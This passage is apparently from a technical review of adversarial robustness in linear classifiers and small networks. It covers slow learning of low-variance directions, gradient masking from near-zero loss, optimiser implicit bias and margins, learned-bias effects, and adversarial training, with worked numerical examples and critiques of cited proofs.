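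For example, let ‖w∗‖₂ = 2 and σ = 1, so that τ is about 0.45, and add noise of standard deviation 0.01 in 10,000 useless coordinates. With a million training inputs, the fully trained weights in those coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.045, compared with 0.01 at the random start. Slow learning can therefore protect the classifier, since an ℓ∞ attack on a typical input needs an ε of only 0.002 after full training, compared with 0.010 if those weights had kept their starting values. Full convergence would improve on the random start only with more than about 20 million training inputs.

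### Directions that help to separate the classes

When a low-variance direction does carry information about the label, the classifier needs a large weight there and gradient descent builds it slowly. Let r be the greatest length of the off-subspace part of any input. The slope of logistic loss is never steeper than −1, so one step changes the off-subspace weights by at most ηr. To contribute 1 to the functional margin of any input, those weights need a length of at least 1/r. Starting from near zero, this takes at least

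1/(ηr²)

steps. With η = 1/σ∥² and r = σ∥/100, that is 10,000 steps for each unit of margin.

Learning such a direction improves robustness only up to a limit. Suppose two inputs from different classes agree in all the leading directions and differ by a distance g in the trailing ones. If the classifier labels both correctly, its decision boundary passes between them, so at least one lies within g/2 of the boundary. If g is only 0.02, training to convergence cannot protect both inputs against a perturbation of size 0.3.

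### The overlapping-boxes model

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* that slow learning of useful directions is a cause of adversarial vulnerability. Three of them had earlier emphasized unused dimensions. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, they proved that a gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space makes two-layer ReLU networks more vulnerable without affecting their accuracy on ordinary inputs. The newer paper, which first appeared as a preprint in 2024, allows the data to vary slightly in the extra dimensions.

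In its model, each class is uniformly distributed over a box. In every high-variance coordinate, class +1 occupies the interval from −k to l − k and class −1 occupies its mirror image, so the classes overlap between −k and k. A coefficient ν measures how much of the data this overlap affects. In the low-variance coordinates, each class fills a much smaller box around its own mean, with standard deviation σ⊥. A classifier that uses all the coordinates can separate the classes perfectly, but one that uses only the high-variance coordinates cannot unless ν = 0.

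Haldar and colleagues analyse logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, with a step size of at most order 1/σ∥². Their Theorem 4.2 gives the number of steps T needed to bring the weights within δ of the minimiser:

- for the high-variance weights, T = Ω(log(D∥/δ));
- for the low-variance weights, T = Ω((σ∥/σ⊥)² log(D⊥/δ)).

Here D∥ and D⊥ are the starting distances from the minimiser, and Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". As σ⊥ goes to zero, the second count goes to infinity, which recovers the case of exactly fixed weights.

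The proof gives an upper bound on the training time, which should be written with O instead of Ω. It shows that the squared distance of the low-variance weights shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − cσ⊥²/σ∥² per step, for some constant c, so a certain number of steps is enough. An upper bound cannot establish that training is slow, but the exact rate from the quadratic approximation does, as does the lower bound for useful directions that follows from the limit of ηr on each step.

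The proof of the upper bounds also has a problem, because it takes a factor that varies from input to input outside an average over inputs. This amounts to assuming that the low-variance gradient keeps its direction when the high-variance weights change. The slow rate still holds, because standard results for smooth, strongly convex functions give it for all the weights together. The fast rate is less certain, because the high-variance weights cannot fully converge before the low-variance weights do if their best values depend on the current low-variance weights, as they generally do.

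Strong convexity also requires the weights to stay in a bounded region, because logistic loss has no finite minimiser on separable classes. Haldar and colleagues assume such a bound.

### A low loss before the useful weights have formed

Theorem 4.3 concerns the training loss instead of the weights. Training cannot reduce the loss below a threshold C, of order ν log 2, using only the high-variance coordinates. The log 2 is the logistic loss of a score of zero, the best score in a region where both classes are equally common. If 1% of inputs fall in such a region, they alone keep the average loss above 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007, until the low-variance weights are large enough to tell the classes apart.

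According to the theorem, gradient descent reaches a loss δ > C in a number of steps that does not depend on σ∥/σ⊥. For δ < C, the number of steps again includes the factor (σ∥/σ⊥)². The theorem states these training times with Ω, but the proof again gives upper bounds. If ν = 0, then C = 0 and the fast rate applies at every loss.

Haldar and colleagues call the case of a small positive ν an "illusion of convergence". The classifier still lacks the weights it needs for inputs in the overlap, but training seems finished because the loss quickly falls to a low value and accuracy is almost perfect. Although starting from zero helps against the fragility that Suggala and colleagues proved, it would not supply these missing weights.

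### Second-order methods

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the quadratic approximation, this divides each component of the gradient by hσᵢ², so every direction converges at the same rate and a full Newton step reaches the minimum, however small σ⊥ is. Haldar and colleagues therefore recommend second-order methods for training robust classifiers.

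Inverting the Hessian of a large network takes too much computation, so the experiments use KFAC. KFAC approximates the curvature with a separate matrix for each layer and builds each matrix from two much smaller ones.

The advantage depends on having useful extra directions and enough data. If a direction has no variance, the gradient and Hessian are both zero along it, so the usual versions of Newton's method also leave the starting weight unchanged. If a direction has a little variance but no information, Newton's method quickly replaces the starting weight with the estimation error τ/(σ⊥√n), which may be larger.

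### Long training on unperturbed images

Haldar and colleagues trained small convolutional networks without adversarial examples on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They compared the Adam optimiser alone with Adam combined with KFAC, in 10 runs of up to 1,000 epochs each. After every epoch they attacked the network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly perturbs an image in the direction that raises the loss while keeping each pixel within ε of its original value.

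The training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, and test accuracy settled near 100% on MNIST and 95% on FashionMNIST. Accuracy under attack kept rising long afterwards at every ε tested, and rose much faster with KFAC. At ε = 0.3, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the networks trained with KFAC reached about 80% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST. Haldar and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 3.5% for an ordinarily trained MNIST network at the same ε.

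On CIFAR-10 they used Adam alone, for 4,000 epochs, because KFAC needed more computing power than they had. This long ordinary training reached about 60% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255, compared with 0% for ordinary training and 47.04% for adversarial training in the earlier work they cite.

Longer training did not make networks with batch normalisation more robust. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using averages over each batch of inputs. Haldar and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to a different implicit bias, which favours equal margins for all training inputs, whereas the bias of ordinary ReLU networks favours making the smallest margin large.

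The theory predicts a rise in robustness long after the loss has flattened, but growing margins on separable data could also produce one, even with no low-variance directions to learn. Haldar and colleagues did not separate the weights or the attacks by principal direction, so their experiments do not show that the gain came from low-variance features. The size of the gain at ε = 0.3 makes that explanation harder to accept, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.3 would overwhelm most low-variance features. It can shift an image by at least 0.3 along any unit-length direction, and by up to 8.4 along one spread evenly over all 784 pixels.

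### Whether the attack ran out of gradient

Accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on true robustness, since a failed attack does not rule out a successful perturbation. The attack in these experiments used a single restart, a step of 2/255 per pixel, and just enough steps to cover the distance ε, which meant 38 steps at ε = 0.3 and only four on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Starting from the original image, a CIFAR-10 pixel can reach the limit only if all four steps change it in the same direction.

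Using too few attack steps can distort comparisons between training methods. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) compared two CIFAR-10 networks under an ℓ2 attack. After five steps, the network trained with increasingly strong weight decay had 7.11% accuracy, while the one trained without regularisation had 0.12%. After 100 steps, the accuracy of the network trained with weight decay was also below 0.1%.

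A near-zero loss causes a different failure. The attack follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the many-class version of logistic loss. As the score of the correct class rises above the others, this gradient shrinks exponentially. The shrinkage alone doesn't affect an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each component. But in 32-bit arithmetic, once the gap between the scores exceeds about 17, the computed probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1. The part of the gradient that would lower the correct score then becomes zero, leaving only the much smaller parts that would raise the other scores. Above a gap of about 100, those become zero too, and the attack stops changing the input.

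Long training can produce this effect without improving robustness, because it makes the weight vector longer. Adam rescales its gradients, so it keeps enlarging the scores when plain gradient descent would have slowed down. Second-order methods can enlarge them even faster. For exponential loss in a single variable, the slope and the curvature are both e^(−z) in size, so each full Newton step adds 1 to the margin however small the loss has become. The training choices that raised measured robustness are therefore also the most likely to weaken the attack.

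Ordinary training can reach this range. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* found that, without regularisation, rounding errors in the same probability calculation put zeros in the training gradient and can stop learning altogether. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) and *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) warn that PGD with cross-entropy loss overestimates robustness.

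Lee and Chandrakasan measured the size of the effect in conventionally trained networks. Many of the images still classified correctly after a single-step attack had a loss below 10⁻⁸. They repeated the failed attacks with a loss that targets the second most likely class and stays large when the ordinary loss is near zero. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4/255 before and after this change.

| Network and data | Single-step attack | PGD |
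|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 19.5% → 10.8% | 2.55% → 1.68% |
| The same with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 28.7% → 9.9% | 6.26% → 0.10% |
| 50-layer wide residual network, TinyImageNet | 19.8% → 3.4% | 2.02% → 0.40% |

In the networks Lee and Chandrakasan tested, the correction lowered accuracy under PGD by at most about six percentage points. A similar correction would leave most of the 80% on MNIST intact. However, Haldar and colleagues kept training for hundreds or thousands of epochs after the loss was near zero, so their networks may have had far larger scores. In Lee and Chandrakasan's small network, weight decay roughly halved the correction for single-step attacks, as expected if long weight vectors were responsible.

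The result with batch normalisation does not settle whether near-zero loss is the whole explanation. If it were, one might expect those networks to seem more robust with longer training too, since batch normalisation did not prevent the problem in Lee and Chandrakasan's tests. But batch normalisation may have kept the scores smaller in the networks of Haldar and colleagues, who do not report score sizes in their preprint.

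The preprint also doesn't report attacks that use more steps, rescaled scores, a different target class or no gradients. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the attack loss would be an easy check, because it leaves every prediction unchanged. Passing a standard set of stronger attacks would still not be conclusive. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable networks whose randomised ensembles had an estimated accuracy close to the best known under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, but virtually zero accuracy under attacks adapted to them. Until someone runs such tests on the long-trained networks, the 60% on CIFAR-10, measured with a four-step attack, is weak evidence of robustness. The MNIST result was measured with a longer attack, but it has the same unresolved problem with near-zero loss.

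## How robust the maximum-margin solution is when training starts from zero

When gradient descent starts from zero, the weights have no component outside the data subspace, which the theorem of Suggala and colleagues relies on. On separable data, training with logistic or exponential loss then approaches the maximum-margin direction, which lies entirely in that subspace. Among linear classifiers through the origin, this one maximizes the Euclidean distance from the boundary to the nearest training input. It can still be fragile to ℓ∞ attacks, and to ℓ2 attacks on new inputs. If training also learns a bias term, even the ℓ2 distances from the training inputs to the boundary can be far smaller than necessary.

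### What the maximum margin guarantees

The maximum-margin direction maximizes the smallest ℓ2 distance from a training input to the decision boundary, so no other direction keeps every training input correctly classified under larger ℓ2 perturbations.

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) restates a known result from robust optimisation that extends this to any attack norm. On separable data, the most robust linear classifier is the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm among those that give every training input a functional margin of at least 1. An algorithm biased towards small weights in that norm therefore finds this classifier without generating adversarial examples or choosing ε in advance.

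The guarantee covers only the training inputs. Suppose 100 training inputs are standard Gaussian noise in 10,000 dimensions, with labels chosen by coin flips. The inputs have length about 100 and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a linear classifier can fit all the labels. The maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary at a distance of about √(10,000/100) = 10 from every training input. It is wrong on half of new inputs, and half of all new inputs lie within 0.67 of the boundary.

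### One strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones

Even on the training set, a large ℓ2 margin can coexist with a tiny ℓ∞ margin. Take a single training input with label +1, whose first coordinate is 1 and whose other 10,000 coordinates are each 0.01. Gradient descent from zero only ever adds multiples of this input to the weights, so w always points along x. With w = x, the score is 1 + 10,000 × 0.0001 = 2 and the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 1 + 100 = 101. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is therefore

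2/101 ≈ 0.02.

A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a score of 1 and an ℓ1 norm of 1, so its ℓ∞ distance is 1, about 50 times as large. No linear classifier through the origin can have a larger distance, because an attack with ε = 1 can set every coordinate to zero.

An attack with ε = 0.02 lowers the strong coordinate only from 1 to 0.98, but it lowers each weak coordinate from 0.01 to −0.01. The weak coordinates' contribution to the score falls from +1 to −1, and the total score becomes −0.02.

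Unlike the off-subspace weights, the weights on the weak coordinates help classify the training input. They increase its ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary from 1 to √2 ≈ 1.41, which is why the ℓ2 maximum-margin direction includes them. Longer training does not shrink them relative to the strong weight, because the direction of w does not change after the first step.

The loss of robustness depends on the size of the weak coordinates. With m weak coordinates of size a, the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is (1 + ma²)/(1 + ma). For m = 10,000, this distance is 0.09 at a = 0.001, 0.02 at a = 0.01 and 0.10 at a = 0.1, so a = 0.01 is close to the worst case.

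### Which attack each optimiser matches

Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent. For a chosen norm, each step direction v minimises ∇L·v + ½‖v‖², where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The ℓ2 norm gives gradient descent. The ℓ∞ norm gives sign descent, which changes every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient.

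Gunasekar and colleagues proved that on separable data, with exponential loss, small enough steps and any starting point, sign descent, gradient descent and coordinate descent each maximise the smallest functional margin divided by the norm of w that defines the method. An input's distance to the boundary, measured in the attack norm, is its functional margin divided by the dual norm of w. Faghri and colleagues combined these results to show that, on the training inputs, sign descent gives the classifier most robust to ℓ1 attacks (which limit the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates), gradient descent the one most robust to ℓ2 attacks, and coordinate descent the one most robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

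The table applies this to the example with one strong coordinate. Every method starts from zero.

| Method | Direction of the weights | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (1, 1, …, 1) | 101 | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0.01, …, 0.01) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.020 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0, …, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sign descent gives the least protection against an ℓ∞ attack, even though its steps have the same shape as one. It spreads the weights evenly, which is ideal against an adversary that can change only a few coordinates, but an ℓ∞ attack can change all of them.

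This correspondence depends on the loss. With squared loss, gradient descent from zero still reaches the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, but Gunasekar and colleagues found that steepest descent in another norm need not reach the exact fit that is smallest in that norm. In their example with the ℓ4/3 norm, the limit depended on the step size and did not approach the smallest-norm fit even as the step size went to zero.

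Robustness also depends on how a model represents its weights. Faghri and colleagues studied convolutional networks without nonlinearities, which compute the same functions as linear classifiers. Gradient descent on these networks tends to find weights concentrated on a few frequencies, which makes the resulting classifier robust to attacks whose size is limited separately at each frequency.

### Adam and its learning-rate schedule

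Adam is often treated as a smoothed form of sign descent. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) reports an earlier finding that, on linear models, Adam without the small constant that prevents division by zero has the same bias as sign descent. In the example, Adam would then be half as robust to ℓ∞ attacks as gradient descent.

Sign descent maximises a margin that has two names in the literature. *Flavors of Margin* calls it the ℓ1 margin, after the norm of the attack, and *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) calls it the ℓ∞ margin, after the norm of the weights. Neither name implies robustness to ℓ∞ attacks.

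Gronich and Vardi showed that the similarity to sign descent depends on how the learning rate changes during training. They analysed a continuous-time version of Adam without the small constant, on separable data, assuming the loss goes to zero. For a linear classifier with a learning rate proportional to a power of the time t, their theorems give three cases.

| Learning rate | What Adam maximises on a linear classifier |
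|---|---|
| Decreasing, but more slowly than 1/t | The same margin as sign descent, if the direction of the weights converges |
| Constant, or growing no faster than √t | The same margin, if the direction of the gradient converges to a vector with no zero entries |
| Growing faster than √t | A weighted ℓ2 margin whose weights depend on the training run |

The third case arises from the running average of past squared gradients that sets Adam's step size in each coordinate. When the loss falls fast enough, new gradients become negligible compared with the early ones still in the average. The relative step sizes of the coordinates then stop changing, and a coordinate that had large gradients early in training keeps a small step size. Gronich and Vardi constructed data sets with two inputs on which changing only the starting weights changes the limiting direction. They also proved that no fixed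 margin describes all of Adam's limits in this case.

Few people train with a learning rate that grows faster than √t, so the third case is mostly of theoretical interest for linear classifiers. But for a network of depth L, the boundary is t^(1/L − 1/2), so a constant learning rate falls into the third case whenever the network has more than two layers.

In practice, Adam's denominator includes a small nonzero constant, which eventually dominates as the gradients vanish. Adam then behaves like gradient descent, with a bias toward a large ℓ2 margin. Gronich and Vardi tested how soon this matters by training three-layer networks to separate even from odd digits in 1,024 MNIST images. For most of training, the margins with the usual constant of 10⁻⁸ were similar to the margins with no constant. Schedules that decayed faster had larger margins of the type associated with sign descent through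 the end of training, so the final ℓ2 phase had not erased the earlier bias.

### A learned bias can spoil even the ℓ2 margin

Most linear classifiers have a bias b and predict sign(w·x + b). Gradient descent usually trains b like any other weight, as if every input had an extra coordinate equal to 1. The maximum-margin theorem then applies to the extended inputs, and training minimises ‖w‖₂² + b² instead of ‖w‖₂² alone. Faghri and colleagues note that their robustness result does not account for the bias.

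Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, showed how much this can reduce robustness. They studied logistic loss on data in an affine subspace, a flat set that need not pass through the origin.

For example, let the training set be (11, 1) with label +1 and (9, 1) with label −1. The second coordinate is always 1, so it cannot distinguish the classes. The best boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 10, which is at distance 1 from both points. It has weights (1, 0) and bias −10.

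Gradient descent from zero finds a different boundary. The first weight has to be at least 1 to separate the scores by 2, and the second weight and the bias then have to add up to −10. The cheapest way to do this is to split the −10 equally, since 5² + 5² = 50 while 10² = 100. The result is w = (1, −5) and b = −5, and the ℓ2 margin is

1/√(1² + 5²) ≈ 0.196.

The two classifiers make identical predictions whenever the second coordinate is 1. But moving (11, 1) to about (10.96, 1.19) puts it on the learned boundary, and nearly all of that change is in the second coordinate, which never varies in the data. The ℓ∞ distance from (11, 1) to the learned boundary is 1/6, compared with 1 to the best boundary.

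The theorem of Nar and colleagues gives the same number. Let r₁, r₂, … be perpendicular unit vectors along which all training inputs have the same coordinates Δ₁, Δ₂, …. Let γ be the best possible margin and B the learned bias, with the weights scaled so that the smallest difference in score between the two classes is 2. The margin after training is then at most

1/√(1/γ² + B² Σₖ Δₖ²).

In the example γ = 1, B = −5 and Δ = 1, which gives 1/√26 ≈ 0.196, so the bound is exact.

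Each update changes the weight along rₖ by Δₖ times as much as it changes the bias. Since both start at zero, the weight is always Δₖ times the bias. This holds for any differentiable loss, not just logistic loss, if the weights and the bias have the same step size.

Nar and colleagues argue that a poor margin is more likely when the data subspace has a lower dimension, because more directions then contribute to the sum of the Δₖ². But B also depends on that sum. If the constant coordinate in the example is D instead of 1, the second weight is −10D/(1 + D²) and the bias is −10/(1 + D²).

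| Constant coordinate D | Second weight | Bias | ℓ2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.99 | −9.90 | 0.71 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 | 0.196 |
| 10 | −0.99 | −0.10 | 0.71 |
| 100 | −0.10 | −0.001 | 0.995 |

The loss of margin is greatest at D = 1 and disappears for large D, because a small weight is then enough to produce the whole offset of −10. Many constant coordinates have the same effect on the ℓ2 margin as a large D. With 10,000 coordinates that always equal 1, D is 100 and the ℓ2 margin is 0.995. But the ℓ∞ distance is only 0.09, because an adversary who shifts all these coordinates by ε changes the offset by almost 10ε.

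Nar and colleagues also state a bound for data near an affine subspace, but it fails in some cases. The bound applies when, along each direction, one class lies at or above Δₖ and the other at or below it. It states that the margin is at most 1/√(B² Σₖ Δₖ²). The points (11, 1.1) and (9, 0.9) meet this condition with Δ = 1. Training gives w ≈ (0.99, 0.10) and b = −10, so the bound is 0.1, but the margin is 1.005, the best possible. The proof squares an inequality whose smaller side can be negative. The proof works if BΔₖ is never negative.

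One remedy that Faghri and colleagues suggest is to subtract the mean of the data before training. This solves the problem in the original example, where the points become (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and training finds the best boundary. In general, centring makes every Δₖ zero, so no weight builds up in the constant directions. Centring does not always recover the exact maximum margin, because training still penalises the bias and the best boundary need not pass through the mean.

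### Training on differences between inputs

Nar and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which they call differential training. It applies the logistic loss to differences between inputs of opposite classes:

Σᵢ Σⱼ log(1 + e^(−w·(xᵢ − yⱼ))),

where the xᵢ are the inputs of one class and the yⱼ those of the other. Any constant coordinate cancels in the difference, and so does the bias. They proved that gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin. Afterwards one places the boundary halfway between the closest scores of the two classes. In the example the only difference is (2, 0), so the weights point along (1, 0), the bias is −10 times the first weight, and the margin is 1.

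Differential training does not remove the effect of random starting weights. The differences have no component along the constant directions, so the weights along those directions also keep their starting values. Starting from zero is still necessary, because otherwise the effect of these weights is diluted only slowly.

The number of pairs grows with the product of the class sizes. Two CIFAR-10 classes of 5,000 training images each form 25 million pairs, but Nar and colleagues found that using a few percent of them gave test accuracy comparable to ordinary training.

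They expected the problem to arise in neural networks because the last layer is a linear classifier on features computed by earlier layers, and these features often occupy few dimensions. In a network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the features had rank 2 under gradient descent with momentum. With Adam or batch normalisation, 20 of the 84 principal components accounted for almost all the variance.

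For networks, the logistic loss on differences did not produce a large margin in the input space, so Nar and colleagues used a squared loss that pushes the difference between the two scores towards 1. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with this loss to distinguish planes from horses in CIFAR-10, and compared it with the same network trained on cross-entropy. Both had zero training error. Test accuracy was 94.65% with the squared loss and 93.65% with cross-entropy.

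Projected gradient descent found small adversarial perturbations for the network trained on cross-entropy, but it needed large ones to fool the other network on most training and test images. The other network was also much more accurate than the cross-entropy network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation.

This comparison changed both the pairing of inputs and the shape of the loss, so it does not show that removing the bias problem caused the improvement. A network trained with squared loss on single images would be the natural control. The result also depends on two standard attacks, neither of which was designed for this way of training.

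### The trade-off for Gaussian classes

With unlimited data, the optimiser's bias no longer matters in the two-class Gaussian model, because the expected loss has a unique minimiser. But the most accurate classifier can differ from the most robust one. Dobriban and colleagues proved that the two are the same under ℓ2 attack when the classes are balanced and the noise is equal in every direction.

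When one class is more common, the best weights still point along the class mean, but the threshold moves. Suppose the means are at distance 1 from the origin, σ = 1, and 20% of inputs belong to class +1. Without an attack, the most accurate classifier answers +1 when the coordinate along the mean exceeds 0.69. For ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, the best threshold is 1.39. This higher threshold increases the standard error from 11.2% to 13.7% but lowers the label-based adversarial risk from 20.8% to 18.6%. Always answering −1 gives an error of 20% with or without an attack, so under this attack the classifier with the lowest standard error does worse than a constant answer.

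Under ℓ∞ attack, a conflict appears even when the classes are balanced. Dobriban and colleagues proved that the best linear classifier gets its weights by soft-thresholding the class mean, which moves each coordinate towards zero by ε and sets it to zero if it is smaller than ε in magnitude. The classifier therefore gives no weight to coordinates that the adversary can reverse.

In a Gaussian version of the earlier example, the class mean has one coordinate of 1 and 10,000 coordinates of 0.01, and the noise has standard deviation 0.5 in every coordinate. The table gives the standard error and the label-based adversarial risk under ℓ∞ attack.

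| Weights | No attack | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.01, …, 0.01), most accurate | 0.23% | 1.7% | 51% |
| (0.995, 0.005, …, 0.005), best at ε = 0.005 | 0.36% | 1.3% | 20% |
| (1, 0, …, 0), best at ε = 0.02 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

Dropping the weak coordinates makes the classifier ten times as likely to err on clean inputs, but it reduces the risk at ε = 0.02 from 51% to 2.5%. Gradient descent on the expected logistic loss converges to the classifier in the first row, because that loss does not depend on ε.

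Whether the classifier in the first row is fragile depends on the reference classifier. If the true label of a perturbed input depends on all the coordinates in the same proportions as the classifier's output does, the classifier matches the reference and its reference-based risk is zero. If the true label depends only on the strong coordinate, as when a person ignores faint patterns in an image, most of the successful attacks are also adversarial under the reference-based definition.

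### The cost of a mismatched bias on new inputs

With limited data, the solution an optimiser tends towards affects how well robustness carries over from training inputs to new ones. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, using adversarial training, which minimises the loss at the worst allowed perturbation of each training input. Among the classifiers that withstand every allowed attack on the training set, steepest descent approaches the smallest one, as measured by the norm that defines its steps.

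They bounded the adversarial risk of such classifiers on new inputs under ℓ∞ attack. For n training inputs in d dimensions and true weights w∗, the main part of the bound is 1/(2√n) times

- ‖w∗‖₁ (max ‖x‖∞ √(2 log 2d) + ε) for the smallest ℓ1 norm;
- ‖w∗‖₂ (max ‖x‖₂ + ε√d) for the smallest ℓ2 norm.

The table evaluates both expressions for d = 512, when every nonzero entry of the inputs and the true weights has size 1.

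| Nonzero true weights | Nonzero input coordinates | Smallest ℓ1 norm | Smallest ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 14.9 + 4ε | 45.3 + 45.3ε |
| 4 | 4 | 14.9 + 4ε | 4 + 45.3ε |
| 512 | 512 | 1,906 + 512ε | 512 + 512ε |
| 512 | 4 | 1,906 + 512ε | 45.3 + 512ε |

With few true weights and few active input coordinates, the ℓ2 preference gives the smaller bound at ε = 0 but the larger one once ε exceeds about 0.26. In the last row, it gives the smaller bound at every relevant ε, because the true labels are robust only to attacks of size up to 4/512, or about 0.008, which keeps the terms with ε small. Matching the optimiser to the attack is therefore not always best for new inputs, but these are upper bounds, and a larger bound does not prove a larger risk.

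Tsilivis and colleagues tested the predictions by training linear classifiers on synthetic data with gradient descent and coordinate descent. They found the largest ε at which some linear classifier could withstand every attack on the training set, then trained with smaller values of ε. When all true weights and input coordinates were active, the gap between training and test accuracy without attacks was similar for the two methods. Under attack, with few training inputs, the gap was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. The bounds had not predicted such a large advantage for coordinate descent.

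The advantage first grew with ε and then shrank. At the largest possible ε, all the methods have the same solution, because only one solution withstands the attack and the optimiser's preference makes no difference.

Changing the representation of the weights had an effect similar to changing the optimiser. Tsilivis and colleagues wrote each weight as a difference of two squares, u² − v², and trained u and v by gradient descent. The model can represent the same linear classifiers, but minimising the ℓ2 norm of u and v corresponds to minimising the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Their theorem guarantees only that training reaches a point meeting the first-order conditions for this minimum. In the simulations, the gap under attack was much smaller than when gradient descent trained the weights directly.

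They also compared gradient descent with sign descent on neural networks, where no comparable formula predicts which method better suits the attack. On MNIST 2s and 7s with ε = 0.2, both methods reached 100% training accuracy under attack with a one-hidden-layer network. On test images under attack, sign descent was 4.11 percentage points more accurate, averaged over three runs. With convolutional networks on all ten digits, gradient descent did better, and its advantage grew with larger ε and fewer training images.

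## Adversarial training with a convex loss

In adversarial training, each gradient step uses the worst allowed perturbations of the training inputs. These perturbations extend outside the data subspace, so training can change the off-subspace weights α. For a linear model with a convex surrogate, the training objective stays convex. Its minimiser may not have the lowest adversarial risk, however, because minimising a convex surrogate does not always minimise the classification error it replaces.

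### The adversarial logistic loss

An ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε can lower the functional margin by ε‖w‖₁ and no more. Logistic loss falls as the margin grows, so its largest value over all allowed perturbations is its value at the lowered margin:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of log(1 + e^(−y w·(x + δ))) = log(1 + e^(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)).

The worst-case margin is y w·x − ε‖w‖₁. It is positive exactly when the classifier labels x correctly under every allowed perturbation. For an input with functional margin 4 and weights with ‖w‖₁ = 80, the ordinary logistic loss is 0.018. With ε = 0.05, the worst-case margin is zero and the adversarial loss is 0.69.

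The adversarial loss is convex in w because it is a maximum over perturbations, and for each fixed perturbation the loss is convex in w. Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019) use this argument for ℓ2 attacks in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, and it works for any norm. However, the adversarial loss is less smooth than the ordinary loss. Under ℓ∞ attack, it has a kink wherever a weight is zero.

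The term ε‖w‖₁ sits inside the logarithm, so unlike an explicit penalty on the weights, its effect depends on the margins and almost vanishes when they are all large. Suggala and colleagues proved that for a linear model the adversary increases the expected logistic loss by at most ε‖w‖∗ and at least ε‖w‖∗/2 times the ordinary error rate. The upper bound holds because the slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than −1, and the lower bound holds because the slope has magnitude at least 1/2 on every misclassified input.

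In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that, for exponential loss on separable data, the outcome depends on whether ε is below or above the largest ℓ∞ margin that any linear classifier achieves on the training set. If ε is below that margin, the adversarial loss has no finite minimiser and the weights grow without bound, as in ordinary training. If ε is above it, no linear classifier withstands every attack, and the adversarial loss has a finite minimiser that also minimises the ordinary loss plus some fixed multiple of ‖w‖₁.

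### A constant pull on the unused weights

Let q be the average over the training set of

1 / (1 + e^(worst-case margin)),

which is the size of the slope of logistic loss at the perturbed inputs. It is close to 1 while the classifier is badly vulnerable and close to 0 once it withstands the attack comfortably. In a coordinate that is always zero in the data, one gradient step changes the weight αⱼ to

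αⱼ − ηεq·sign(αⱼ).

The adversary's perturbation causes all of the change in the unused weights. It moves each one towards zero by the same amount, ηεq, whatever its size, whereas weight decay shrinks each weight by a percentage and so never brings it to exactly zero.

The earlier two-input example has training input (1, 1, 1, 1), its mirror image, and 10,000 unused coordinates with starting weights of scale s = 0.01. We set ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01 and start the four used weights near zero. At first ‖α‖₁ is about 80, so the attack on the unused coordinates lowers both margins by about 8, and q is nearly 1. Each step therefore moves every unused weight 0.001 closer to zero. After about ten steps ‖α‖₁ has fallen to about 20, and after about 25 steps the classifier labels both training inputs correctly under every attack of size 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent with the same loss and step size would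 need about 180,000 steps to reach the same robustness.

The weights oscillate around zero instead of settling there. With q held at 1, a weight that starts at 0.0083 reaches 0.0003 after eight steps, then alternates between −0.0007 and 0.0003. The width of this oscillation is ηεq, so it narrows as q falls. When ε is too large for any classifier to withstand, q does not fall to zero, and only a shrinking step size stops the oscillation.

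A large step size makes the oscillation a problem from the start. With η = 1/4, the first step moves each weight by 0.025, more than the magnitude of nearly all the starting weights. Most of them change sign and grow in magnitude, and ‖α‖₁ rises from 80 to about 170. The classifier is then more fragile in the unused coordinates than it was before training. The next step roughly undoes this, and the cycle continues for about ten steps, until the used weights have grown enough for q to fall.

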